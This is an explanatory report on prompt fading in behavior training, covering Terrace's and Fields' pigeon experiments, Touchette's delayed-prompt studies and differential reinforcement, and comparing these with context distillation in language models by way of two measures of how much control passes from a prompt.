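# Prompt fading in behavior training and context distillation in language models: does control pass fully from the prompt?

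## What prompts do in behavior training and in language models

In prompt fading, an instructor helps a learner do a task correctly, then withdraws the help in steps until the ordinary situation is enough to bring out the behavior. Teachers use it widely with children who have autism or other developmental disabilities, and animal trainers use it too. Context distillation trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to respond without a piece of text, such as a page of instructions, the way it did when that text was in its input.

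Prompt fading and context distillation both start with behavior that depends on a prompt and try to make it occur without the prompt. Good performance after training is not enough to show that they have fully succeeded, because a learner can perform very well without the prompt and still do better when it returns. Nobody seems to have tested the two methods in the same experiment, so any comparison is an inference from separate studies of very different learners.

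### Stimulus control, natural cues and prompts

A girl comes in from the garden with muddy hands. Her father says "wash your hands", and she washes them. In the long run, he would like her to wash them because she sees the dirt, without being told.

The dirt is the natural cue, the stimulus that should produce the behavior once the teaching is over. Behavior analysts, who study how surroundings and consequences shape what people and animals do, call this cue the discriminative stimulus. The father's words are a prompt. A factsheet from Virginia Commonwealth University's Autism Center gives a classroom example. A teacher hands a student a worksheet, which is the natural cue for the student to write their name on it. If the student doesn't, the teacher adds a spoken prompt to write it.

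*EBP Brief Packet* (Sam, 2024), a guide for people who teach autistic learners, defines a prompt very broadly, as any help a learner gets in using a skill. *Prompt and Prompt-Fading Procedures* (Schnell, Cengher and Kisamore, 2023) calls prompts "supplemental stimuli that evoke correct responding", and adds that the instructor has to arrange for control to pass from the prompt to the natural cue. The father's voice is supplemental because it is not part of the situation in which he eventually wants the washing to happen.

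Adults use prompts because a reward can only strengthen behavior that occurs. If the girl never washes on seeing dirt, her father has nothing to praise. Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues (2015), in *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions*, describe the prompt as a cue that the adult inserts between the natural cue and the behavior, so that the behavior happens and a reward can follow. They have in mind both children who cannot yet do the behavior and children who can but do not yet do it in response to the natural cue. The girl with the muddy hands is in the second group, since she already knows how to wash.

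A stimulus controls a response when the probability of the response changes with the presence or absence of that stimulus. In the father's case, dirt controls washing if P(washing | dirt) is clearly higher than P(washing | no dirt) when he says nothing. If he speaks every time the girl's hands are dirty, and at no other time, even a perfect record of clean hands doesn't show whether she is responding to the dirt or to his words. To find out, he has to run a test trial, called a probe, in which he says nothing when her hands are muddy and sees what she does.

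The trainer hopes the probe will show transfer of control, in which a response that depended on the prompt comes to depend on the natural cue. This transfer is not guaranteed. A learner may learn nothing about the natural cue because the prompt beside it already predicts the outcome (psychologists call this blocking), and some children keep waiting for the prompt long after they could respond without it.

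### Ways of fading

Instructors have four main ways of withdrawing a prompt in steps:

- Most-to-least help: start with as much help as the learner needs, such as guiding the child's hands under the tap, and then give less.
- Least-to-most help: let the learner try alone first, and add help only after an error or silence.
- Delaying the prompt: keep the prompt as it is, but give it later and later after the natural cue, so that the learner has time to go first.
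- Weakening a stimulus: make some added or exaggerated feature of the materials, such as a color or a smell, fainter or less extreme from step to step.

*Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* gives an example of most-to-least help. The experimenters wanted 12 children to point with an index finger at an item they liked. For each child, they first looked for the least intrusive prompt that produced a correct point on three trials in a row. This was full physical guidance for ten children and a demonstration to copy for the other two. They then reduced the help from that level.

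Least-to-most help works in the opposite order, increasing within a single question. In *RECALL prompting hierarchy improves responsiveness for autistic children*, an adult asks a child a question, such as what a dog did. If the answer is wrong or missing, the adult lays out three picture cards (the dog running, swimming, jumping) and names the options. After another error, or ten seconds of silence, the adult removes a wrong card and asks again, then removes the other wrong card, and finally supplies the answer. Because each question starts without help, it includes a small probe of what the child can do alone. With most-to-least help, the learner always has some assistance until the last step, so the instructor has to schedule separate unprompted trials to find this out.

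A delay also gives the learner time to respond before the prompt. In *Acquisition of Incidental Bidirectional Naming*, the researchers wanted participants to repeat a spoken name, such as "sapphire", when matching pictures. At first the prompt came immediately. The researchers then increased the delay to as much as six seconds, and returned it to zero if the participant still had not said the word by then.

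Detection dog training offers an example of weakening a stimulus. *Calibrating canines* proposes a standard training odor whose concentration trainers can set anywhere from very strong to below the dog's threshold. A trainer can begin with a strong target odor and a faint version of the odor that the dog should ignore, so the dog is unlikely to make a mistake. This is hard to do with real explosives such as TNT, which give off very little odor.

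Spoken prompts can also be faded gradually. In *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, a therapist was teaching a girl, Scarlett, to press a button to ask for her favorite things back. The therapist shortened the prompt from "Press the button" to "Press the b", then "Press", then "P", and then stopped giving it. The therapist also waited 15 seconds before each prompt, so the procedure combined weakening the prompt with delaying it. If Scarlett did not press the button on her own in the session after the prompt was removed, the therapist began the next session with the whole sentence again.

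Time delay seems to be the most common choice, at least for teaching people to make requests. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, a review of that literature, found time delay in 68.2% of cases where the request was meant to replace problem behavior and in 61.5% of the other cases, which it classed as training in making requests. Least-to-most help was used in 12.4% and 21.2% of cases, respectively, and most-to-least help in 9.4% and 1.9%.

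Prompting almost certainly works as a way to teach. Sam cites a 2020 evidence review that counted 133 single-case studies (which follow a few learners closely and compare each with their own earlier performance) and 7 group studies in its favor. In *A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures*, Cengher, Budd and colleagues (2018) examined 46 experiments, most of which compared two or more fading procedures, and found all the procedures generally effective. Prompts that alter the materials did better than prompts the instructor performs, and comparisons among instructor prompts gave mixed results on efficiency. The review counted a procedure as effective if learners acquired the behavior, but a learner can acquire a behavior and still do it more reliably with the prompt than without.

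### Contexts, weights and context distillation

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. If C is the text already there and X is a continuation made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, then

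P(X | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × P(x₃ | C, x₁, x₂) × …

Everything the model writes therefore depends on the text before it. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the user's message, often without the user seeing it, to specify what kind of assistant the model should be, what it should decline to do, or which facts it should use. In the formula, the system prompt is part of C. AI researchers often call any such text a prompt, but this report uses "context" to distinguish it from the teacher's prompt.

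In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made a plain language model act like a polite and helpful assistant just by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's question. This is an unusually clear case of what behavior analysts call control, because the response probabilities differ with and without the text, and deleting it undoes the effect at once. The conversations also take up room in an input of limited length, and the computer has to process them each time the model is used this way.

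The other way to change what a model writes is to change its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, usually to make desired outputs more probable. The change then remains whatever text the model is given next.

Training a model on a text makes similar text more likely in its output, but doesn't have the same effect as putting that text in its context. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy example. If the context contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. If the model is instead trained on the same list and starts with an empty context, it doesn't give 64 an especially high probability, though it will pick up the counting quickly if someone begins a sequence.

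Context distillation targets that second effect. The teacher is a model with the context in its input, and the student is usually a copy of the same model without the context. Training adjusts the student until its responses match the teacher's. If this works, the student's weights now do what the context did for the teacher.

The parallel with the muddy hands example is fairly direct. The context corresponds to the father's words, the user's message to the natural cue, and running the student without the context to a probe. One difference is that the girl hears the prompt many times before it is withdrawn, whereas in this basic form of distillation the student never has the context in its input during training, so there is no gradual withdrawal.

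### Two measures of what remains

To ask how much control has passed from the prompt, one needs scores with and without the prompt, both before training and after it. Take an invented example, which could describe a child or a model (for a model, read "context" for "prompt"):

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40% | 90% |
| After training | 85% | 93% |

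The share transferred is the gain in the score without the prompt, as a fraction of the gain that the prompt itself gave before training:

share transferred = (score without prompt after training − score without prompt before) ÷ (score with prompt before − score without prompt before)

Here that is (85 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 45 ÷ 50, which makes 90%.

Residual dependence is what the learner still loses when the prompt is absent:

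residual dependence = score with prompt after training − score without prompt after training

Here that is 93 − 85, or 8 percentage points.

The two measures can disagree because they compare the learner's unprompted performance with different baselines. The share transferred uses the earlier prompted performance, while residual dependence uses the current prompted performance, which training may have changed. In the example, the unprompted score is 5 points below the old prompted score (90 − 85), and the prompted score has risen by 3 (93 − 90), which together make up the 8 points of residual dependence. Had the unprompted score reached 90%, the share transferred would be 100%, but 3 points of residual dependence would remain.

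The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, and this case is easier to misread. Suppose that after training the learner scores 60% both with and without the prompt. Residual dependence is zero, but only 40% of the prompt's benefit has transferred, and the learner has mostly stopped responding to the prompt. Residual dependence can be negative if the prompt has become a distraction, and the share transferred can exceed 100% if the learner ends up better alone than it ever was with the prompt. When the prompt made little difference originally, the share transferred is almost meaningless, because dividing by a small number exaggerates any change.

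The precision of both measures also depends on the number of trials. A difference of eight percentage points is fewer than two trials for a child who gets 20, but 80 questions for a model that answers 1,000. Studies also report different scores. Calculating the share transferred requires three of the four scores and calculating residual dependence requires two, so an experiment may provide enough scores for one but not the other. When instructors choose a prompt because it already works every time, as they did for the 12 children learning to point, the prompted score before training is close to 100% by design.

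Neither measure can establish that the natural cue now controls the behavior. A girl who washes her hands every ten minutes, muddy or not, would score perfectly on every muddy-hands trial, with full transfer and no residual dependence. Her father would have to watch what she does when her hands are clean to see that the mud isn't what makes her wash.

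## Pigeons taught line orientation by fading out color

Pigeons learn to tell red from green fairly easily, but many fail to learn the difference between lines at different angles. This makes color a convenient prompt. An experimenter can project a line, the natural cue, onto a colored background, let the bird respond correctly because of the color, and then take the color away to see whether the bird has learned anything about the line.

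The bird pecks at a key, a small disk lit from behind. Pecking can earn food when the key shows one stimulus, called positive, but earns nothing when it shows the other, called negative. In these experiments the key shows only one stimulus at a time, so a bird that has learned the difference pecks during the positive stimulus and waits during the negative one, when a peck counts as an error.

### Terrace's errorless transfer

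Until the 1960s, the leading theory of discrimination learning held that an animal had to make errors, because it had to respond to the negative stimulus and go unrewarded. Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination learning with and without “errors”*, showed that pigeons could learn to peck at red and not at green with hardly any errors if the negative stimulus was very easy to ignore at first. Bertolino (2019) describes the steps in a doctoral thesis, *Étude de la procédure de stimulus fading dans l’apprentissage d’une discrimination visuelle*. The negative stimulus began as a dark key that lasted five seconds. During the first session, Terrace lengthened the dark periods to 30 seconds, cut them back to five, brightened the green until it matched the red, and then lengthened the periods again. By the end of the third session, the green lasted three minutes. Birds trained this way made at most 13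 errors. The birds that made the most errors had 21 sessions with red alone before green appeared at full brightness.

In that experiment Terrace was gradually bringing in a stimulus that the bird should ignore. In a second experiment he gradually took a prompt away. Terrace (1963), in *Errorless Transfer of a Discrimination Across Two Continua*, reports that his training on red and green had produced no errors at all in 12 cases out of 12. He then moved birds from the colors to a vertical line (positive) and a horizontal line (negative). Steele (1977), in *Transfer of Stimulus Control By Temporal Fading*, gives the schedule for the three ways in which he did this:

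- Abrupt switch: after 15 sessions with the colors, the birds saw only the lines.
- Superimposition without fading: in sessions 11 to 15, the vertical line appeared on the red key and the horizontal line on the green key. From the start of session 16, the birds saw only the lines.
- Superimposition with fading: sessions 11 to 15 were the same, but Terrace dimmed the colors gradually during session 16 until only the lines were left.

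A fourth group learned the lines without training on color. Terrace trained every group until it completed four sessions in a row without an error.

The birds that had the colors faded out made no errors with the lines, while the other three groups made many. The two groups that saw the lines on colored keys make the most informative comparison, because their training differed only in how the color disappeared in session 16. Both had five sessions in which line and color appeared together. If those sessions had given the lines full control, the group without fading should have responded correctly once the color was gone. Terrace found that superimposition had produced some "incidental learning" about the lines, but too little for these birds to respond correctly without the color.

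Terrace's experiment shows that pigeons could learn about lines without errors through fading. It doesn't show that they need fading to learn, since every group reached the same standard. The errors also had a lasting effect. When Terrace returned the three color-trained groups to red and green for four sessions, the birds that had learned the lines through fading still made no errors. The other birds made errors, although they had originally learned the colors without any. They also responded permanently faster to the positive stimulus.

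In the fading group, the lines gained control without the colors losing it. "Transfer" is slightly misleading here, because it implies that one cue loses control as another gains it. By the measures defined earlier, nearly all of the prompt's benefit transferred, since the birds performed as well with the lines alone as they had with color. Residual dependence is harder to judge. Terrace tested the colors and the lines separately after training, and his error count could hardly have revealed a small further benefit from showing both, because the birds were already making no errors.

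Other experimenters have had mixed success with fading. Bertolino describes an experiment in which Arantes and Berg (2009) taught pigeons red and green on a touch screen, paired the colors with two sounds of different loudness, and then dimmed the colors. Only the pigeons trained this way learned to respond to the sounds, so fading can work across senses. But when Karpicke and Hearst (1975) used Terrace's method of gradually introducing a negative stimulus, only nine of about 30 pigeons learned with fewer than 30 errors. "Errorless" therefore describes Terrace's own results better than it describes fading in general.

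### Testing the color and the line separately

Correct pecking at lines on colored keys doesn't show whether a bird is responding to the lines, the colors or both. But Steele points out that Terrace's birds must have begun to use the lines while they could still see the color, because they made no errors. If they had relied only on color until it was too faint to see, they would have had to learn the lines from scratch at that point and would have made errors.

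Fields, Bruno and Keller (1976), in *The stages of acquisition in stimulus fading*, used probes to track the shift in control from color to line, though delaying the prompt is another way to track it. Their pigeons started with a red key and a dark key. The experimenters put a line on each key, at a different angle. They gradually brightened the lines, and only then gradually dimmed the red. Along the way they inserted probes that showed the red without a line, or a line without the red.

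The lines gained no control over pecking while they were getting brighter, even though the birds saw them together with a color they already responded to. The lines began to control pecking only as the red grew dimmer, at first in combination with the dim red and then through their angle by itself. The probes also showed when in the fading the birds would respond reliably to the lines alone.

This is quite strong evidence against the idea that a learner will pick up the natural cue just from seeing it often enough beside the prompt.

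### Blocking and a worked example

Fields and colleagues attributed their result to weakened blocking. Vom Saal (1967), in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, had already found blocking in pigeons, whose earlier training with color reduced the control a tone could gain. In the line training, red already predicted food, so the line added no information. Dimming the red made it a weaker predictor of food, so the line could then add information.

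A formula that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 makes this idea precise. Here it serves only as an illustration, with invented numbers, and is not Fields and colleagues' own model. Each cue has a strength, which stands for how far the animal expects food because of that cue. After a trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

change in strength = rate × (outcome − summed strength of all cues present)

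The outcome is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. The term in brackets is the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. (Training a language model by gradient steps has a similar property, in that the model changes little when its prediction is already right.)

Suppose that red has a strength of 1, the line has a strength of 0, and the rate is 0.2. On a rewarded trial with both present, the line gains

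0.2 × (1 − (1 + 0)) = 0

It would gain nothing on the next trial either, or on the thousandth. Now suppose that the experimenter dims the red and that this halves its contribution to 0.5. The line gains

0.2 × (1 − (0.5 + 0)) = 0.1

The dim red was present too, so its strength also rises by 0.1, to 0.6. On the next trial the gap is 1 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.3, and each cue gains 0.06. If the experimenter leaves the red at this level, the two cues keep gaining equally until the gap closes, with the line at 0.25 and the dim red at 0.75. The experimenter can then dim the red again. The table tracks the line's strength through three such steps, each lasting until the gap closes, and then through the complete removal of the red.

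| Step | Red's contribution at the start | Line's strength at the start | Gap | Line's strength at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red at full strength | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| First halving | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Second halving | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| Third halving | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.578 |
| Red removed | 0.000 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 1.000 |

At the end of the first halving, the two cues together have a strength of 1, so the bird should respond as well as ever. The line alone has only a quarter of that, which may be too little to make the bird peck. If so, in a probe at this point the bird would respond to the combination but not to the line alone, much like the first of the two stages that Fields and colleagues found. The line reaches full strength only after the red has gone, because at each earlier step the red makes up half of the gap.

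The example also shows that faster learning can come with more errors. If the experimenter removes the red at once, the gap is 1 and the line gains 0.2 on the first rewarded trial, more than on any trial in the gradual version. But the line starts with no strength, so the bird has no cue for when to peck. With gradual dimming, the combined strength in this example never falls below 0.5. This agrees with Terrace's finding that birds could learn the lines after an abrupt switch, but only by making many errors.

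The formula doesn't fully fit Terrace's finding that superimposition produced some incidental learning, because the line should gain nothing when red is at full strength. Perhaps red had not reached full strength after ten sessions. The two experiments may also have differed in sensitivity, since a line too weak to make a bird peck on a probe could still help it learn faster later. The example also assumes that red's contribution falls in proportion to its brightness and that both cues change at the same rate, and neither assumption need hold for a real pigeon.

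### Dimming the rewarded or the unrewarded color

If the line gains control because red becomes a less reliable predictor of food, it should matter which color the experimenter dims. Fields (1978) tested this in *Fading and Errorless Transfer in Successive Discriminations*. His pigeons first learned that red was positive and green was negative, and then he added lines at different angles. He dimmed only the red for some birds, only the green for others, and both for the rest. Before each dimming, he showed the lines alone on a dark key.

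The lines gained control without errors when Fields dimmed the red, whether or not he also dimmed the green, but they gained none when he dimmed only the green. The Rescorla-Wagner formula predicts the same result. Food comes only on red trials, and as long as the red isn't dimmed, it already fully predicts the food. The line therefore gains no strength on those trials, whatever happens to the green. Fields interpreted his results similarly, as an effect of changes in how well the color and the line each predicted food.

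Changing the display from session to session is therefore not enough to produce transfer. The birds whose green grew dimmer also saw a gradual change alongside the same kind of lines, but the probes detected no learning about the lines. Together with the 1976 probes, this is good evidence that pairing a prompt with a natural cue may not transfer control, and that withdrawing the prompt can cause the transfer.

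Dimming the green did affect what the birds learned about the lines. When Fields dimmed both colors, only the lines' angle, which distinguished the positive line from the negative one, gained control. When he dimmed only the red, more than one property of the lines did. Bertolino adds that in that condition, pecking at the line probes first increased, and only later did it decrease for the negative line while continuing for the positive one. This is probably because the birds could still recognize the negative stimulus by its bright green, so any white line would have worked as a signal to peck on the other trials. Withdrawing a prompt can therefore transfer control to a feature of the natural cue that the trainer didn't intend, and a probe with only the positive line wouldn't reveal this.

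A trainer can also make a prompt less useful without dimming it. Westbrook and Miles (1970), in *The effect of a fading procedure upon the acquisition of control*, rewarded pigeons for pecking when a tone and a light came together. In one condition, the negative stimulus was a noise with a dark key, so the birds could go by either the sound or the light. In testing, the tone had very little control over their pecking. In another condition, the negative stimulus was a noise with the light on, so the light no longer distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials, and the tone gained strong control.

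Westbrook and Miles introduced the light in the negative stimulus suddenly for some birds and gradually for others. The tone gained strong control in both cases, and there was evidence that with gradual introduction it did so without any pecks at the negative stimulus. As in Terrace's experiment, the gradual change seems to have kept the birds from making errors, while what they eventually learned depended on which cue could predict food.

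### Weaker colors and rewarded probes

The finding that lines gain no control while they are getting brighter turned out to depend on how bright the colors were. In his next study, *Acquisition of stimulus control while introducing new stimuli in fading* (1979), Fields first found the dimmest red and green at which the pigeons still pecked only at red. He then added white lines, made them gradually brighter, and faded out the colors. Bertolino, who compares the studies, reports that with these dim colors the lines could gain control while they were being introduced, before Fields began fading the colors.

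This qualifies the 1976 result but doesn't overturn the explanation. The colors were already much dimmer when the lines appeared, so they may have been strong enough to keep the birds from making errors but too weak to completely block learning about the lines. If so, a trainer doesn't have to start with a prompt at full strength. Starting with the weakest prompt that still works could give the learner more reason to notice the natural cue from the beginning.

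The probes, which showed the lines alone, make this result harder to interpret because they also seemed to help the lines gain control. Fields (1985), in *Reinforcement of probe responses and acquisition of stimulus control in fading procedures*, examined one way this can happen. He took pigeons through three rounds of fading from colors to lines, with a probe at each level of fading. Pecking on the probes earned food only in the second round, and the birds needed substantially fewer levels to complete the fading in that round. A control experiment ruled out the order of the rounds and the particular stimuli as explanations.

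On a rewarded probe, the line is the only thing that predicts food. In the numerical example, a line that starts at zero would gain 0.2 on such a trial, compared with 0.1 beside the half-strength red. Similarly, if the father stays silent to see whether his daughter washes her muddy hands, and praises her when she does, he learns whether the dirt is enough to prompt her and also makes it more likely to be enough next time. When an experimenter uses rewarded probes throughout training, the final result reflects both the fading and the unprompted practice, so a trainer who copies only the fading may get less transfer.

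## Delaying the prompt to find the moment of transfer

When Fields dimmed colors gradually, he needed separate probes to find out when the lines began to control responding, and rewarding the probes sped up the change he was measuring. An experimenter who delays the color doesn't need separate probes, because each trial starts with a period in which the learner sees only the lines and can respond without help.

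### Touchette's red key

Touchette (1971), in *Transfer of stimulus control*, tried this with three adolescent boys with severe intellectual disability. Each boy first learned to press a red key instead of the white key lit beside it. Touchette then added a different black figure to each key. The figures were the natural cue, and the red color was now the prompt.

At first the red and the figures appeared together. After each correct response, Touchette delayed the red by another half second on the next trial. A boy who made no errors would therefore see the figures alone for 0.5 seconds on the second trial, 1 second on the third, and so on. The brightness of the red did not change.

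Until the red appeared, only the figures distinguished the correct key from the other one. A boy who pressed the correct key before then was either using the figures or guessing. With two keys, a guess is right half the time, so one correct early response is weak evidence. But if the correct key switched sides unpredictably, a boy who was guessing would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. A run of correct early responses is therefore good evidence that the figures have taken control, and the trial on which the run begins marks the moment of transfer.

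One of the boys, CJ, needed the red on each of the first 14 trials, by which time the delay had reached 6.5 seconds. The delays in those trials add up to only about 45 seconds. From trial 15 on, he responded correctly before the red appeared. The other two boys began responding without the red just as abruptly.

Behavior can change abruptly even when learning is gradual. The Rescorla-Wagner formula can illustrate this if we stretch it a little. It usually treats a trial as a single moment, so a figure shown with a fully effective red should gain no strength. With a delay, the boy sees the figure first, when he may not yet expect anything, and the red then signals that a reward is available. Suppose that the delay starts on the second trial and that each delayed trial moves the figure's strength 20% of the way toward 1. The strength would be 0.2 after one delayed trial, 0.36 after two and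 0.91 after eleven. If the boy presses before the red appears only when the strength is above 0.9, he will wait for the red on the first 12 trials and press early from trial 13. An observer would see a sudden change, although the strength had been growing since the second trial.

These numbers are invented, and Touchette wrote before Rescorla and Wagner published their formula. But the example suggests how a delay could avoid blocking without weakening the prompt, by letting the natural cue come first.

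The procedure also works with animals, and the delay doesn't have to grow. MacDonall and Marcucella, in *Cross-modal transfer of stimulus control in the albino rat*, trained rats to press a lever according to the location of a light or a click. They presented the old and new cues together for several sessions and then started the new cue three seconds before the old one. Control passed without errors from light to click and from click to light.

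### Reversing the figures

Touchette also reversed the task, so that the wrong figure became the right one. The boys learned a series of these reversals without errors, and with each one they tended to need fewer trials to start responding before the red appeared.

The lack of errors suggests that the red still controlled the boys' responses after the figures had also come to control them. When the task reversed, the figure a boy had learned to press was on the wrong key. To avoid an error, he had to follow the red and ignore what he had just learned about the figures. Terrace's pigeons also kept responding correctly to the colors after learning the lines.

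The faster transfer has at least two possible explanations. By the second or third reversal, the boys could already tell the figures apart, so they only had to learn which one was now correct. They may also have learned something more general, that the figures were worth looking at or that they didn't have to wait for the red. In either case, the number of trials before transfer depends partly on the learner's past experience, not only on how hard the natural cue is to learn.

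### A boy who kept waiting

Touchette's procedure failed with another of the boys, HJ, when the natural cue was tilted lines. HJ waited for the red through 40 trials as the delay grew to 17.5 seconds. If the delay started at zero and grew in half-second steps, he waited at least five minutes in total.

HJ could do this without making errors because the red always came eventually. Once the colors have faded out completely, a pigeon has to use the lines or make errors, but a learner whose prompt is only delayed can be right every time without learning anything about the natural cue. Waiting takes longer, but a patient learner may not mind. Errorless performance during a delay procedure is therefore evidence of transfer only if the learner is responding before the prompt.

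Touchette then taught HJ the lines separately, through a different fading program, and returned him to the delay procedure. This time HJ began to respond before the red appeared on trial 6. If the delay again started at zero, the red was due after 2.5 seconds on that trial, compared with the 17.5 seconds he had waited before.

Even a learner who already knows the natural cue will take a few trials to show it. On the first trial the red appears immediately, and on the second it appears after half a second, which is hardly enough time to look at two lines and press a key. HJ's five prompted trials therefore don't mean that he needed five more trials to learn the lines. CJ's 14 prompted trials probably also include a few where the delay was too short to respond before the red appeared.

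Touchette cautiously inferred from HJ's results that control can pass from one cue to another only if both control the response at the same time. In HJ's first attempt, the red controlled his pressing but the lines did not, so a longer delay only made him wait longer. After the separate training, both cues could control which key he pressed, and a short delay was enough to make him use the lines. CJ's results can also fit this account if the figures gained control during his 14 prompted trials, while the red still had it.

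The pigeons that Fields and colleagues trained give the idea some support, since they too went through a period in which both cues mattered. But HJ was only one boy, and the fading program gave him more practice with the lines as well as a different kind. He might have transferred eventually if Touchette had continued the delay, though 40 trials without any sign of transfer make this less likely.

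If Touchette is right, delaying a prompt gives the learner an opportunity to learn the natural cue, and then shows whether the learner has begun to use it, but doesn't reliably teach it. If a learner is still waiting for the prompt after many trials, the trainer would do better to teach the natural cue another way than to keep increasing the delay.

### Waiting for the prompt and not knowing the cue

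If the father from the earlier example waits a little longer each day before telling his daughter to wash her muddy hands, she may just stand at the sink until he speaks. She may not have connected the dirt with washing, or she may know what to do but think she is supposed to wait until he tells her. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but she needs teaching only in the first.

Oppenheimer and colleagues (1993), in *Investigating the generality of the delayed-prompt effect*, tried to replicate Touchette's experiment with 34 people. They found both kinds of learner, but their results were much less clear than his. Only four people learned to tell the figures apart without errors. Ten responded before the red appeared and chose wrongly, and twelve did not respond before it appeared.

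Of the twelve who failed to respond before the red appeared, at least six had not learned to tell the figures apart, as in HJ's first attempt. But five people who waited for the red showed on later tests that they had learned the figures. For these five, the red seemed to give "permission to respond", signaling when to press a key but no longer which key to press.

This complicates Touchette's measure. Correct responses before the prompt show that the natural cue has control, but waiting for the prompt doesn't show that it lacks control. The procedure would record no transfer for the five people who knew the figures and waited, although they would be able to choose correctly in a test without the red. Their results also suggest that Touchette's condition isn't sufficient for transfer, even if it is necessary, because both the red and the figures could guide their choices and they still waited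 for the red.

The ten people who responded too early show a different problem. During a delay, learners can guess as well as give answers they know, and those who dislike waiting have a reason to guess. So delaying a prompt doesn't guarantee errorless learning, although it usually works for teachers. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that the successful procedures in education are often quite different from their own and Touchette's, so it's hard to say how often teachers should expect these failures.

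Some learners may wait because the prompt spares them the effort of attending to the natural cue. Glat, Gould and colleagues (1994) used a delayed cue to teach a person with moderate intellectual disability to match printed words to spoken names. Across three experiments, the learner typically waited for the cue, except when the task required repeating the spoken name first. Repeating a name requires hearing it, so this step probably made the learner attend to the spoken name, which a learner who waits for the cue can ignore. Adding the step is a much smaller change than HJ's separate training, but it may have worked for a similar reason. The study had only one learner, so it is hard to know how far the remedy generalizes.

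### Rewarding responses before the prompt

A delay gives the learner a reason to respond before the prompt, because an early response brings the reward sooner. Suppose a learner takes two seconds to respond and there are five seconds between trials. A learner who always responds before the prompt can complete a trial every 7 seconds and earn about 8.6 rewards a minute. If the prompt comes after 6.5 seconds, waiting for it increases the time per trial to 13.5 seconds and reduces the rate to about 4.4 rewards a minute.

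Touchette and Howard (1984) asked whether this difference in reward was what drove the transfer. They compared three ways of rewarding correct responses in a delayed-prompt procedure:

| Reward before the prompt | Reward after the prompt | Rewards per minute for going first (invented example) | Rewards per minute for waiting (invented example) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every response | Every response | 8.6 | 4.4 |
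| Every response | Every third response | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Every third response | Every response | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Transfer came faster when the rewards favored responding before the prompt. A trainer can therefore speed up transfer without changing the prompt, by rewarding unprompted responses more than prompted ones. This is useful when a learner knows the natural cue but waits, since that learner mainly needs a reason to respond before the prompt. It seems less likely to help someone in HJ's original position, who would have had to guess.

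With the timings in this example, the rewards in the last row favor waiting for the prompt only while the delay is under 14 seconds. Beyond that, responding before the prompt earns more, even at a third of the reward per response. Lengthening the delay therefore increases both the time available to respond early and the incentive to do so, and a schedule meant to favor waiting may stop favoring it.

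Olenick and Pear (1980), in *Differential reinforcement of correct responses to probes and prompts in picture-name training*, taught picture names to three children with severe intellectual disability. On prompted trials the experimenter said the name for the child to copy, and on separate probe trials the experimenter only showed the picture. The most effective arrangement for all three children was to reward every correct answer on probes but only one in six or eight on prompted trials. Probes never included a prompt, so the children had nothing to gain by waiting for one. Rewarding unprompted answers more often therefore seems to do more than discourage waiting.

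Favoring unprompted answers is often more efficient than rewarding prompted and unprompted answers equally, but not always. Campanaro, Vladescu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Skill Acquisition Under Varying Onsets of Differential Reinforcement*, reviewed four studies that compared equal rewards with one way of favoring unprompted answers, including those of Touchette and Howard and of Olenick and Pear. Favoring unprompted answers was more efficient for seven of the nine participants and made no difference for the other two. Three other studies tested several ways of favoring unprompted answers. One of these ways was the most efficient option for seven of the ten participants, and equal rewards were best for the other three. All of these studies measured how quickly learners reached a standard, not how much they still depended on the prompt afterward.

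Instructors must also decide when to start favoring unprompted answers. If they do so before the learner can answer alone, almost every answer earns the poorer reward and the learner may stop responding. Touchette and Howard avoided this at first by rewarding prompted and unprompted answers equally while the prompt came without a delay. But when Campanaro and colleagues taught three autistic children to name pictures, favoring unprompted answers from the start was most efficient in six of seven comparisons. All three children had previously received better rewards for unprompted answers, so they may have been unusually ready to respond to the difference. If instructors wait too long, a learner who keeps earning full rewards for prompted answers may come to depend on the prompt.

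## Children who went on needing the prompt

Suppose a teacher wants a child to pick a card showing the letter E over one showing an F. The teacher could point at the E and, over many trials, hold the finger farther away. Or the teacher could draw the E with a huge bottom bar, the only part that the F lacks, and shrink the bar until the letter looks ordinary. Either prompt can get the right answer, but a child can follow a finger without looking at the letters. A child who picks the card with the huge bar is already using the feature that distinguishes E from F.

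Schreibman (1975), in *Effects of within-stimulus and extra-stimulus prompting on discrimination learning in autistic children*, compared these two kinds of prompt. An extra-stimulus prompt, such as the finger, adds a cue to the task, so the child has to respond to both the prompt and the natural cue. A within-stimulus prompt, such as the huge bar, exaggerates the relevant part of the natural cue. The children usually failed to learn without a prompt. They always failed with the extra-stimulus prompt but usually learned with the within-stimulus prompt. The results were the same for visual and auditory cues.

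The children usually learned when the prompt was part of the natural cue, so the tasks were probably not too hard for them. Blocking may explain some of the difference. A finger has nothing in common with an E, so learning to follow the finger doesn't help a child once it is gone. A huge bar looks much like a slightly smaller one, so what the child learns about the first should carry over to the second.

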